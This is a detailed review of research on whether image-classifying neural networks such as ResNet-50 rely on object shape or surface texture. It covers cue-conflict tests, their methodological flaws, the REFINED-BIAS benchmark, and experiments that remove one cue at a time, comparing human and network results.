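The categories and the procedure come from an earlier study, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), which had people and networks choose from the same answers. People naturally say "dog" rather than "German shepherd", so the study grouped a subset of ImageNet's classes under the 16 everyday categories. It then added up the probabilities a network gave to all the classes in each category and took the category with the highest total as the network's answer.

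For the cat with elephant skin, the probability for "Indian elephant" counts towards "elephant", but the test ignores the probability for "indri", a kind of lemur, because none of the 16 categories includes lemurs. A network also can't answer "I don't know".

The people sat in a dark cabin with their heads on a chin rest. In each trial, they fixed their gaze on a square for 300 milliseconds, then saw the picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. The standard CNNs in the test process a picture in a single pass, whereas the brain also sends signals back from later stages to earlier ones. The short exposure and the noise limit that feedback, though they probably don't eliminate it. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Burgert and colleagues object that the icons showed silhouettes, which may have biased people towards shape.

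Before the experiment, participants practised on 320 ordinary photographs and heard a beep when they made a mistake. This feedback is unlikely to have taught them to prefer one cue, since shape and texture agree in ordinary photographs. The experimenters gave neutral instructions for the conflict pictures. They asked participants to click on the category they saw, or guess if unsure, and told them there was "no right or wrong answer".

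### Silhouettes, outlines and unfamiliar pictures

A simpler test of whether a network can use shape is to remove the texture and see whether it still recognises the object. Geirhos and colleagues tried this first. They converted the 160 object photographs to greyscale, to black silhouettes on white, and to line drawings made by an edge-detection program. They also tested the 48 texture pictures on their own. Five to ten people took part in each of these experiments.

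People and networks recognised almost all the original photographs and the textures, and they did equally well in greyscale. The networks were much less accurate than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider on line drawings. These results are consistent with networks depending on texture, but Geirhos and colleagues did not consider them conclusive, because the photographs used for training included nothing like a line drawing. Networks often fail on unfamiliar kinds of picture, whichever cue the picture retains.

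*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) tested two CNNs, AlexNet and VGG-19, on 40 outline drawings. Neither network's first choice was right for any of the drawings, although people named them all easily. VGG-19 put "envelope" among its five most likely answers for 19 of them. Baker and colleagues suggest that white paper with thin black lines looks, locally, like photographs of envelopes. An outline drawing may therefore still have a texture that a network trained on photographs associates with envelopes.

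The conflict pictures were meant to avoid this problem. They fill the frame with colour and detail, and Geirhos and colleagues describe the pictures' statistics as natural. That description is easier to defend for conflict pictures than for line drawings, but the networks still hadn't been trained on images like a cat covered in elephant skin.

### The results of the conflict test

The table shows the share of people's and networks' answers that matched the shape category and the share that matched the texture category, excluding answers that matched neither.

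| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks classified the images by texture more often than by shape, though AlexNet's split was fairly close to even. Geirhos and colleagues found similar results for three more networks, one of them much deeper than ResNet-50 and one designed to be very compact.

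The percentages in the first column are what researchers now call *shape bias*. If $n_s$ is the number of pictures a network assigns to the shape category and $n_t$ the number it assigns to the texture category, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

A score of 100% means that every answer matching either cue matched the shape. The formula excludes answers that match neither cue, which are common. Geirhos and colleagues mention in a footnote that a substantial fraction of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

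Hermann and colleagues repeated the test in 2019 with networks they had trained themselves, and they report the separate counts. Their ResNet-50 gave the shape category for 11.7% of the pictures and the texture category for 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore

$$\frac{11.7}{11.7 + 48.4} \approx 19.5\%$$

The remaining 39.9% of its answers matched neither. Of the 1,200 pictures, the network classified about 140 by shape and about 580, slightly less than half, by texture. It gave some other answer for about 480. Its shape bias of 19.5% means that it followed texture in about four out of five of the answers that matched either shape or texture.

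*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports another run of the unmodified test, in which ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4% and 65.8% of its answers matched one cue or the other, or about 14% shape answers and 52% texture answers. The result for ResNet-50 therefore replicates well, but the scores of other networks varied more. AlexNet scored 42.9% in the original test and 28.2% in the replication by Hermann and colleagues, and VGG-16 fell from 17.2% to 11.2%. The three networks kept the same ranking, but the score is evidently a property of a particular trained copy rather than of the architecture.

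Shape bias is a ratio, so it also doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as that of a network with 80% shape answers and 20% texture answers. A program that picked one of the 16 categories at random would match the shape 6.25% of the time and the texture equally often, for a shape bias of 50%. A rise in shape bias from 20% towards 50% could therefore mean that a network has begun to use shape or that it has become worse at recognising anything in these pictures, and readers need the separate shape and texture percentages to tell which.

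### Could people have answered by texture?

The human score of 95.9% suggests that people see both cues and prefer shape. To check this, Geirhos and colleagues ran the conflict test on two more groups of ten people. They told one group to ignore the texture and click on the shape, and its answers were almost the same as those given under neutral instructions. They told the other group to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but it still answered mostly by shape. The researchers concluded that people find shape extremely difficult to ignore.

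Hermann and colleagues reexamined the second group's data and found that people named the right texture category only 14.2% of the time, when guessing would have given 6.25%. Their median response time was also longer, at 942 milliseconds compared with 828 under neutral instructions. These results fit the explanation that shape is hard to ignore, but they also fit a simpler one, that people often couldn't tell what the texture was. Someone who sees a cat with an odd grey surface and doesn't recognize the surface as an elephant's will answer "cat" whichever cue they prefer. Their shape bias would be close to 100% because they couldn't identify the texture.

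So the human figure probably overstates how strongly people prefer shape when they can recognise both cues, but people and networks still differ. ResNet-50 identified the texture category in about half of these pictures and the shape category in about one in nine, while people did well on shape and had trouble with texture even when they tried.

### An independent test with texture only on the object

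In the style-transfer pictures, the new texture covers the background as well as the object. Baker and colleagues instead took 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of man-made objects, and filled each with the surface of something else. They made a teapot with golf-ball dimples, a camel with zebra stripes and an airplane with otter fur. VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, then classified the pictures using all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In pilot tests, people readily named all the objects by shape.

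VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for five of the 40 pictures and the texture for four. Its five most likely answers included the shape for eight pictures and the texture for seven. Based on first choices, its shape bias would be $5/9$, or 56%, but this is based on only nine pictures because the other 31 answers matched neither cue. The network's answers for the otter-fur airplane were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook".

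Baker and colleagues also compared the probabilities the network gave to the two labels for all 40 pictures. The texture label had the higher probability for 23 pictures and the shape label for 17. This is a mild preference for texture, and chance could produce it in a sample of this size. A later paper from the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, nevertheless summarises the finding as "the networks classified based on texture", which is a much stronger claim than the counts support.

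The network recognized the shapes of man-made objects better than those of animals. It gave the shape label a higher probability than the texture label for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only three of the 20 animals. The average probability of the correct shape label was 17.9% for man-made objects and 1.75% for animals, while the texture label averaged between 3% and 4% for both. Baker and colleagues offer several explanations. Sofas come in many fabrics, while leopards all have the same kind of coat, so a network may learn to discount texture for furniture. Animals also change their outline when they move. Or the network may pick up small pieces of contour, which distinguish a trombone from a hammer better than they distinguish one four-legged animal from another.

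Under the first two explanations, the preference would be a sensible response to the training data, and so a data gap. The experiment can't confirm this, partly because each silhouette appeared with only one texture. If the animal silhouettes happened to get the more recognisable textures, they would lose to them more often for that reason alone. Geirhos and colleagues paired every shape category with every texture category, so such accidents are less likely to affect their results.

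In both studies, networks did much worse than people on shape, but the strength of their preference for texture differed. The studies also differ in the number of possible answers, the choice of source pictures and the area the texture covers, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Geirhos and colleagues ran their own control experiment with filled silhouettes, on 32 people. People again went by shape, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker than with style transfer. The researchers considered these pictures harder to interpret, because filling a silhouette doesn't separate shape from texture cleanly. Still, both studies suggest that the size of the preference depends a good deal on how the conflict between shape and texture is created.

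### Local pieces of shape

Baker and colleagues also collected 20 pictures of glass figurines from the internet, which have an object's shape but the surface of glass. Neither AlexNet nor VGG-19 got any of them right on its first guess. VGG-19 included the right answer in its top five guesses for a shark and a grand piano, but it failed on five other glass pianos of much the same shape. Many of the wrong answers were glass or metal kitchenware, such as "water jug", so surface seems to have mattered more than outline in these images.

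The networks recognised some black silhouettes, which have no informative texture, and Baker and colleagues used these to test what kind of shape information the networks relied on. They first scrambled the arrangement of each object's parts, which destroyed its global shape but left many pieces of its contour intact. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they instead kept the global shape and altered the contour locally, people had no difficulty, but the networks could no longer classify the pictures correctly.

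This result complicates the choice between the shape hypothesis and the texture hypothesis. A network that recognises a silhouette from fragments of its edge isn't using texture in the ordinary sense, but it isn't recognising the object as people do either. In a style-transfer picture, such fragments can come from both the object and the many clocks or bottles used as its texture. A "texture" answer may therefore depend partly on local shape.

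### Winning a conflict and mattering in a photograph

The conflict test can distinguish rules that give the same answers on every ordinary photograph. People and networks saw the same pictures and chose from the same 16 answers, but mostly chose differently, so the networks learned a different rule from the one people use. The test can also detect a change in the learned rule. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet that replaces natural textures with the styles of paintings, its shape bias on the same pictures rose from 22% to 81%.

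The texture hypothesis, however, was that texture is more important than shape for recognising objects, and texture can determine the answer when the two conflict without being very important for recognition. Suppose a network chooses between "cat" and "elephant" by adding up the evidence for "cat", and a total of $s$ gives "cat" a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. A cat's shape contributes 2 and its fur contributes 3, so an ordinary cat has a total of 5 and the probability of "cat" is 99%. If elephant skin replaces the fur and contributes $-3$, the total is $-1$, the probability of "cat" drops to 27%, and the network answers "elephant". But if someone blurs the fur until it contributes nothing, the total is 2 and the probability of "cat" is still 88%.

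A second network might have a shape contribution of 0 and a fur contribution of 5. It would classify the ordinary cat with the same confidence as the first network and also answer "elephant" for the cat with elephant skin, but it could only guess when the fur is removed. Both networks have a shape bias of 0%, although the first would still classify images fairly well without texture.

Burgert and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. A network may follow a cue in a conflict because the cue is conspicuous, and it may rely heavily on a cue in ordinary pictures even if that cue doesn't dominate in conflicts. A plausible example of such reliance is a network that recognises dogs by their shape and uses the coat only to tell breeds apart. Given a dog with a car's surface, it would answer "dog" and score as shape-biased, because the test merges all the breeds into one category.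 But it would get many of ImageNet's 120 breeds wrong without the coat.

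## Faults in the conflict test and attempts to repair it

The conflict test can show which cue has more influence only if its pictures don't favor either one. But in the style-transfer pictures, the texture fills the frame while the object takes up only part of it. Critics have also objected to the content of the texture pictures, the icons people clicked on, and the scoring.

### Texture in the background

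Max Wolff and Stuart Wolff tested the effect of the background in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*. They used the same trained ResNet-50 and changed only the test pictures. The table shows the network's shape bias on several versions of the pictures, with the shares of all pictures that it assigned to the shape category and to the texture category, calculated from their figures.

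| Test pictures | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% |
| Landscape behind the object | 55.2% | 32% | 26% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| White background, object at half size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% |
| White background, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% |

The unchanged network gave the shape category three times as often with a white background as with the original one. As Wolff and Wolff faded the original background back in, the preference for texture rose roughly linearly.

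A white background removes texture but also gives the object a crisp outline. The landscape version removes the texture without leaving the surroundings blank, and its score is lower, at 55.2%. Some of the rise to 66.3% with the white background may therefore come from the outline, though a landscape could also distract the network. With either background, the network gave at most about half as many texture answers as it did on the original pictures.

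Shrinking the object shifts the balance further. At half size, an object has half the length of outline but a quarter of the surface, and the network's shape bias rose to 87.7%. At quarter size, shape bias rose slightly again, but the share of shape answers fell from 50% to 38%, so the network was recognising less. Wolff and Wolff also noticed that some pictures cut off part of the object, such as the tip of a knife. Excluding those pictures made little difference with the original backgrounds but raised shape bias on white backgrounds to 72.8%.

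They found a similar effect of area when they trained small networks on artificial pictures made from three simple shapes, three patterns and four colours. The networks favoured the features that covered the most pixels, whether shapes, patterns or colours, and the preference reversed when the large and small features swapped sizes. This fits the earlier experiment with the circle and the square, but ten artificial features are weak evidence for the broader conclusion that CNNs have no preference between shape, texture and colour when other things are equal.

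Defenders of the original result can point to the filled silhouettes used by Geirhos and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues, which have texture only inside the object. The networks still leaned towards texture, though less strongly. Wolff and Wolff reply that filling a silhouette erases the contours inside it, such as a cat's eyes or a car's windows, while style transfer preserves them. This is a good reply because Geirhos and colleagues' definition of shape includes those inner contours. By that definition, a style-transfer picture with a blank background is a fairer test than a filled silhouette.

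### A test closer to the one for children

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, also varied the background, but modelled their test on the experiments in which children extend a new word. Each trial used three pictures: an anchor, one with the anchor's shape but a different texture, and one with its texture but a different shape. They took the list of numbers that a network computes for each picture just before its output layer, and measured the cosine similarity between the anchor's list and each of the other two. If the anchor was more similar to the picture with the same shape, they counted a decision for shape. One of the two pictures is always more similar, so this method doesn't discard any answers.

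Tartaglini and colleagues made the background whiter in six steps. On the original pictures, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose shape in 2% of trials. On a white background, it chose shape slightly more often than texture, while vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and let all the patches exchange information, chose shape in 70% to 80% of trials. The pattern was very similar when the researchers used the original classification method instead of comparing pictures.

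In this experiment, a ResNet-50 with random weights also appeared to have a shape bias, which was suspicious because it had learned nothing. The two pictures with the same shape had identical outlines in the same place, so their pixels overlapped, and even random filters could produce similar outputs for them. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore repeated the test with objects of different sizes in random positions. All the networks still matched pictures by shape more often than by texture.

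They then combined 16 unfamiliar shapes with 16 new textures, which is closest to what psychologists do with children. When the positions were random, the untrained ResNet-50 chose shape about half the time, as it should. The trained one chose shape more often, so training on ImageNet had taught it something about shape that it could apply to objects it had never seen. But all the networks did worse on shape than they had with familiar objects, and some preferred texture when the objects were large.

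In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues tested 86 networks on pictures with masked backgrounds, using a version of the score that corrects for accuracy. The scores rose substantially across the whole range. Masking raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on Stylized-ImageNet had raised scores on the original pictures. Masking can't make a network better at recognising shapes, so a rise of this size after retraining doesn't prove that the network has improved at this. When Doshi and colleagues traced which parts of a picture determined the answers of a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, they often found small, textured fragments rather than whole objects. They note that *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) had reported something similar.

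The claim that a ResNet-50 favors texture over shape therefore holds when texture fills the whole picture but not when it covers only the object. The difference between networks and people holds up better, because people saw the original pictures, with texture in the background, and still answered mostly by shape. Even on white backgrounds, a third of ResNet-50's matching answers were for texture. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may have trouble separating an object from its background, which would be a difference from human vision but not quite a preference for texture.

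### Colour, local shape and icons

Burgert and colleagues object that these textures also carry colour and local shape. Their example is a boat rendered in the texture of chairs. Parts of the chairs are still visible, so a network that answers "chair" may have recognised a chair's leg or back.

Kim and colleagues tested whether style transfer separates the two cues cleanly. They compared how well networks recognised each category in the conflict pictures with how well they recognised it in silhouettes and in edge drawings. If the separation were clean, success with the shape cue would correlate with success on both kinds of drawing, and success with the texture cue would correlate with neither. But success with the shape cue correlated mainly with success on the edge drawings and hardly with success on the silhouettes, while success with the texture cue was partly correlated with success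 on the drawings. The "shape" in these pictures therefore seems to consist largely of local edges, and the "texture" seems to include some shape.

Geirhos and colleagues can answer that their definition of texture allows for this, and that they concluded that CNNs use local textures instead of global shapes. Since a chair leg is local on any definition, the objection doesn't affect the finding that networks don't go by overall shape. It does undermine what most people took from the paper, that networks go by surface pattern. The objection is weaker for categories with fur or skin, because patches of these contain few pieces of outline.

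Colour is harder to rule out. The networks recognised ordinary photographs equally well in greyscale, so they didn't need colour to identify the objects. But colour may still affect their answers when shape and texture disagree, since grey, for example, is a useful clue that an image shows an elephant. A greyscale version of the conflict test would help to settle whether it does.

The complaint about the silhouette icons, which Tartaglini and colleagues share, applies only to the human results. Someone who saw both a cat and elephant skin, and had no instruction about which to report, might well have picked the icon that matched the outline. People who were told to go by texture still answered mostly by shape, but they clicked on the same icons, so their results can't show what effect the icons had. Burgert and colleagues used written names instead of icons in their own experiment, but they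 showed people photographs with one cue weakened, not conflict pictures.

Kim and colleagues add direct evidence that people found the textures hard to recognise. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the old conflict pictures, and the participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. These problems with the human results don't affect the networks' scores.

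### The ratio and the list of answers

Kim and colleagues found a practical case in which shape bias misleads because it is only a ratio. They reduced the precision of the numbers stored inside several ResNets from 32 bits down to as few as 2, which saves memory but damages the network. Accuracy on ImageNet fell while shape bias on the conflict pictures rose, so someone looking only at the ratio would have concluded that the damaged networks saw more like people.

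The 2019 result for ResNet-50 doesn't depend on this flaw, since the separate counts show that the network recognised the texture far more often than it would have by guessing. The flaw matters more when researchers use the score to rank networks or to judge whether a new training method has worked.

Kim and colleagues also object to limiting the answers. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test discards "rabbit", as it did "indri", and may count the answer as recognition of a cat's shape. When they allowed all of ImageNet's labels, CNNs on average named the shape in 4% of the old pictures and the texture in 21%. With the limited list, the averages were 20% for shape and 30% for texture.

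For most of the networks, limiting the list of answers raised the measured shape bias only slightly, so the preference for texture is a little stronger when all labels are allowed. ResNet-50 has a shape bias of about 19% with all labels and 22% with the limited list, and VGG-16 has 10% and 11%. The averages above suggest a much larger effect, since they correspond to a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the limited list. But 13 of the 14 CNNs score below 30% with the limited list, so the averages must come from a different way of counting.

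The limit also makes sense when comparing networks with people, which requires a common list of answers, but it isn't needed to describe what a network does by itself.

### Separate pictures for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues then built a new benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, to correct all these faults. It has 20 classes, each covering one or more ImageNet labels. People mainly need shape to recognise ten of the classes, such as clock and hourglass, and texture to recognise the other ten, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. The researchers collected 300 pictures per class, ten from ImageNet and the rest from the web, for a total of 6,000.

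To make a shape picture, the researchers cut the object out of its background, blurred its interior to weaken the texture, and drew the remaining contours as white lines on black. To make a texture picture, they cut patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearranged them so that no larger structure remained. People then checked the pictures by eye and removed bad ones. The main conclusions were the same without this check.

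A network gets a separate score for each cue, which Kim and colleagues call its sensitivity. If $r_i$ is the position of the correct label when the network ranks all its labels from most to least likely, the sensitivity over $N$ pictures is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Suppose a network is shown three outlines of hourglasses and ranks "hourglass" first, second and fourth. Its shape sensitivity is $(1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 \approx 0.58$. If it ranks "strawberry" first, first and tenth for three strawberry textures, its texture sensitivity is $(1 + 1 + 1/10)/3 = 0.70$. Its shape preference is then $0.58/(0.58 + 0.70)$, or about 45%. If only first choices counted, it would score 1/3 for shape and 2/3 for texture, and its shape preference would be 33%. The rank-based score gives partial credit for near misses, so it usually produces less extreme preferences.

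In the tests, 66 people saw the new pictures and 22 saw the old ones. Kim and colleagues measured how far people agreed using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture on the new pictures, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 on the old ones. If 16 answers were equally common, a kappa of 0.29 would mean that two people gave the same answer for about one picture in three. Accuracy on the new pictures was 99% for shape and 87% for texture.

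The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new benchmark. People who saw the old pictures had to find two cues in the same image, which is harder than naming a single cue shown alone. The participants were also members of the researchers' laboratory and their acquaintances. Still, an agreement of 0.29 is poor and supports the suspicion that many of the old textures were hard to recognise.

### What the new benchmark found

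CNNs recognised far more of the new pictures. On average, their first choice was right for 46% of the shape pictures and 63% of the texture pictures. This partly answers the worry that CNNs fail on drawings merely because drawings are unfamiliar to them. The table compares five networks on the old and new tests.

| | Shape bias, old pictures | Shape sensitivity, new pictures | Texture sensitivity, new pictures |
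|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26% | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| VGG-16 | 11% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| VGG-19 | 15% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-50 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 29% | 0.64 | 0.52 |

ResNet-50 is almost equally sensitive to shape and texture on the new pictures. AlexNet and VGG-16 still do better with texture, while the much deeper ResNet-152 does better with shape. The ranking also changes, with AlexNet going from the highest shape bias of the four networks in the 2019 experiment to the lowest shape sensitivity of the five here.

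The separate scores also cast doubt on an apparent success of adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small alterations designed to fool it. A ResNet-50 trained against relatively large alterations had a shape bias of 74% on the old pictures, compared with 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On the new pictures, it was less sensitive than the ordinary network to both shape (0.43 against 0.56) and texture (0.50 against 0.57). Its high shape bias evidently didn't come from being better at recognising contours.

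### Does the choice of classes create a new bias?

The benchmark draws its shape pictures and texture pictures from different classes. One of ResNet-50's two nearly equal scores therefore measures how well it recognises the contours of clocks and hourglasses, and the other measures how well it recognises the surfaces of strawberries and corals. Replacing a few textures with harder ones would lower the texture score and make the same network look more shape-based. So a preference of 50% has no fixed meaning, though differences between networks tested on the same classes can still be informative.

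The selection also favours each cue where it works best. Outline is a useful cue for an hourglass, whose surface is mostly plain glass, so a network trained on ImageNet may learn that outline and still identify cats by their fur. Baker and colleagues found a split of this kind in VGG-19, which did much better on the shapes of man-made objects than on those of animals. A test that uses hourglasses only for shape and cheetahs only for texture can't show whether a network neglects the shape of a cheetah.

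Kim and colleagues defend the selection on practical grounds. They point out that the 16 older categories came from research on degraded images and include many rigid objects with distinctive outlines, such as cars and boats, whose metal surfaces are little help in identifying them. This criticism is fair and helps explain why Geirhos and colleagues had to use crowds of objects as textures. But if the older categories favoured shape, it is even more notable that the networks classified images by texture.

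The researchers tested their benchmark on 32 versions of ResNet-50. They expected four families of training methods to increase the preference for shape and adversarial training to leave it unchanged. All five results matched these expectations with the selected classes, but none did with classes that neither cue clearly identifies. Kim and colleagues conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive classes. Another possibility is that these training methods change how networks use shape only where shape is already the best cue, and the results are consistent with both explanations. The expectations are also uncertain because they come from what each method is supposed to do. If researchers validate a benchmark against such expectations, they can't easily use it to show that a method failed.

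REFINED-BIAS also no longer has any conflicts. Each picture has one cue, so the test measures how well a network can use shape or texture alone, and the "preference" is a comparison of those two abilities. A network could be equally good at both and still answer by texture every time the cues disagree. So the new scores contradict the idea that ResNet-50 is poor at using shape, but they don't show which cue it would follow in a fair conflict. The best evidence on that question is still the masked pictures, on which it went by shape about two times out of three. Neither kind of test measures how much the network depends on each cue in an ordinary photograph, which *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls feature reliance.

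## Testing networks by removing shape or texture

The conflict test measures a network's *preference* between cues that disagree. Burgert and colleagues instead measured its *reliance* on a cue, which is the accuracy it loses when the cue is missing. They weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and counted how many objects networks and people still recognised. Three of the four researchers work at BIFOLD, a Berlin institute. According to its article *Rethinking how models "see"*, the team originally wanted to compare networks for everyday photographs with networks for satellite images, but the conflict pictures only cover everyday objects.

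A removal test can miss a cue that the network uses. Suppose a cat's shape and its fur each contribute 4 to the evidence for "cat", on the scale used earlier, where a total of $s$ gives a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. With both cues the probability is above 99.9%, and with either one alone it is 98%. The test would show almost no reliance on either cue, although the network uses only these two. A small drop in probability therefore shows only that the network can recognize the cat without that cue.

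### Shuffling, filtering and greyscale

Burgert and colleagues removed shape by cutting each picture into equal squares and shuffling them. They used a three-by-three grid to remove what they call global shape and a six-by-six grid to remove local shape. The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so the squares are about 75 pixels wide in the first grid and 37 in the second. A dog's whole head may stay intact in one of the larger squares but probably not in one of the smaller ones. The finer shuffle also destroys the overall outline, so the "local shape" condition removes both kinds of shape.

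The researchers removed texture with a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings, giving the most weight to pixels of similar colour. A dog's fur blends into an even tone, but the edge between the dog and a lawn remains because their colours differ so much that the filter mostly averages each side separately. The researchers removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

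To check how well each method removed shape or texture, they measured each cue in two ways, scaled so that the original picture scores 1. For texture, they measured how much brightness varies within windows of 11 pixels and how much of the picture consists of fine detail. For shape, they compared the edges and brightness gradients of the altered picture with those of the original, position by position. The finer shuffle left an average texture score of 1.00 and an average shape score of 0.18. The bilateral filter left 0.52 for texture and 0.80 for shape. A Gaussian blur removed more texture (leaving 0.35) but also more shape (leaving 0.66), so they preferred the bilateral filter. Jiang and colleagues later ran the same check on greyscale pictures and found all four measures above 0.99.

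By these measures, the filter left about half of the texture, while the shuffle destroyed more than four fifths of the shape. The shuffled pictures got a perfect texture score, but the formula lowers any value above 1 to 1, so the score can't reflect fine detail that the shuffle adds. The shape measures can also understate how much shape remains. When Jiang and colleagues moved a picture five pixels sideways, its shape scores fell sharply, although anyone could still see what it showed.

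### People and networks on 800 photographs

The test used 800 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. Burgert and colleagues chose the ones that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently and added some by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. Twenty people each saw every photograph once, either in its original form or with one of the four alterations, so four people saw each version of a photograph. The timing was the same as in the conflict test, but participants answered by clicking on one of 16 written names or on a button marked "not clear".

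For the networks, the researchers added up the probabilities within each category, as in the conflict test, but counted an answer as correct only if the right category had a total above 0.5. They then divided the accuracy on the altered pictures by the accuracy on the originals. The table shows this relative accuracy for people and five networks.

| | No global shape | No local shape | No texture | No colour | Accuracy on originals |
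|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% | 95.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% | 93.1% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% | 94.0% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% | 92.9% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% | 93.6% |

ConvNeXtV2 is a recent CNN, and ViT is a standard vision transformer. CLIP is a vision transformer that learned from 400 million captioned pictures.

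The basic ResNet-50 recognised about 26% of the finely shuffled pictures ($0.954 \times 0.276$), while guessing among 16 categories would give about 6%. People recognised about 74% ($0.969 \times 0.763$). Removing local shape lowered accuracy the most for both, but the drop was far larger for the network.

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. They add that better training can reduce this reliance, since the two ResNet-50s have the same architecture but the modern one went through the training set 600 times instead of 100, with the pictures altered much more heavily. However, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two other CNNs with elaborate training, still kept only 24% and 22% of their accuracy without local shape.

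In the same table, the basic ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy when the filter removed about half of the texture, while people lost 2%. Part of this difference probably comes from the network's general fragility, because it also lost 8% in greyscale, where people lost almost nothing. As with line drawings, each loss combines reliance on the missing cue with trouble with an unfamiliar kind of picture.

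The 0.5 threshold makes the networks look worse. A person who leans slightly towards "dog" can click on it and be right, but a network that gives "dog" 45% gets no credit, even if every other category has less. People could also decline to answer, which narrows this difference somewhat. When Burgert and colleagues accepted each network's most probable answer instead, the basic ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy without local shape, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%. That put ConvNeXtV2 less than two percentage points behind people, compared with about twelve under the 0.5 threshold. Burgert and colleagues describe the results under the two rules as nearly identical, which is true of the order of the cues but not of this gap.

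The choice of photographs also affects the results. Pictures that a ResNet-50 classifies very confidently probably contain several strong cues, so losing one does less damage. On ImageNet's full set of 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. The 38% loss from removing texture was nearly twice as large as on the selected photographs with their 16 broad categories. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. The exceptions mostly make sense. The network kept an unusually large share of its accuracy on zebras, corn and stone walls after shuffling, and the Chesapeake Bay retriever was among the classes where accuracy fell most without texture, as one would expect if the coat helps to tell breeds apart.

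### Matching the damage

To infer from these numbers that the ResNet-50 relies more on local shape than on texture, one has to assume that the shuffle and the filter remove similar amounts of useful information. Jiang and colleagues tried to put the two on a common scale. They described each picture by a fixed set of measurements of its patterns at several scales in 21 regions, with no neural network involved. They then computed

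$$J = \frac{S_B}{S_W}$$

where $S_B$ is how far apart the categories lie in these measurements and $S_W$ is how widely the pictures within a category scatter. The damage done by an alteration is $1 - J_{\text{altered}}/J_{\text{original}}$. If $J$ falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues tested five CNNs, including a ResNet-50. They used Gaussian blur to weaken texture and, instead of shuffling, a distortion that stretches the picture smoothly but unevenly to weaken shape. At equal damage, all five networks kept less accuracy after the blur than after the distortion. By this test, the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

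But much of the reversal may come from the new ways of altering the pictures rather than from matching the damage. At one fixed setting, before any matching, the ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy after the blur and 72% after the distortion, and four of the five networks showed the same order. Blur also weakens fine contours, which Burgert and colleagues would count as local shape. In Jiang and colleagues' check, it reduced the match between the original and altered brightness gradients to 0.57. The common scale also depends on the measurements behind it. Of two alterations that reduce $J$ equally, one can still leave the pictures less like those a network was trained on.

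Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on these choices. Their experiment is good evidence that the order of shape and texture changes with the tools used, but weaker evidence that texture comes first.

### What shuffling adds and what it leaves

Shuffling creates straight edges where unrelated pieces meet, and a network might fail because of those edges. Burgert and colleagues tested this by copying the two-pixel-wide borders from a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled one. With an eight-by-eight grid, the borders alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, and full shuffling reduced it to 7%. With a four-by-four grid, the figures were 81% and 55%. The artificial edges can't explain the whole effect, but they could explain a good part of it. The researchers note that the borders also cover some real contours, so this control slightly overstates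 the harm done by the edges themselves.

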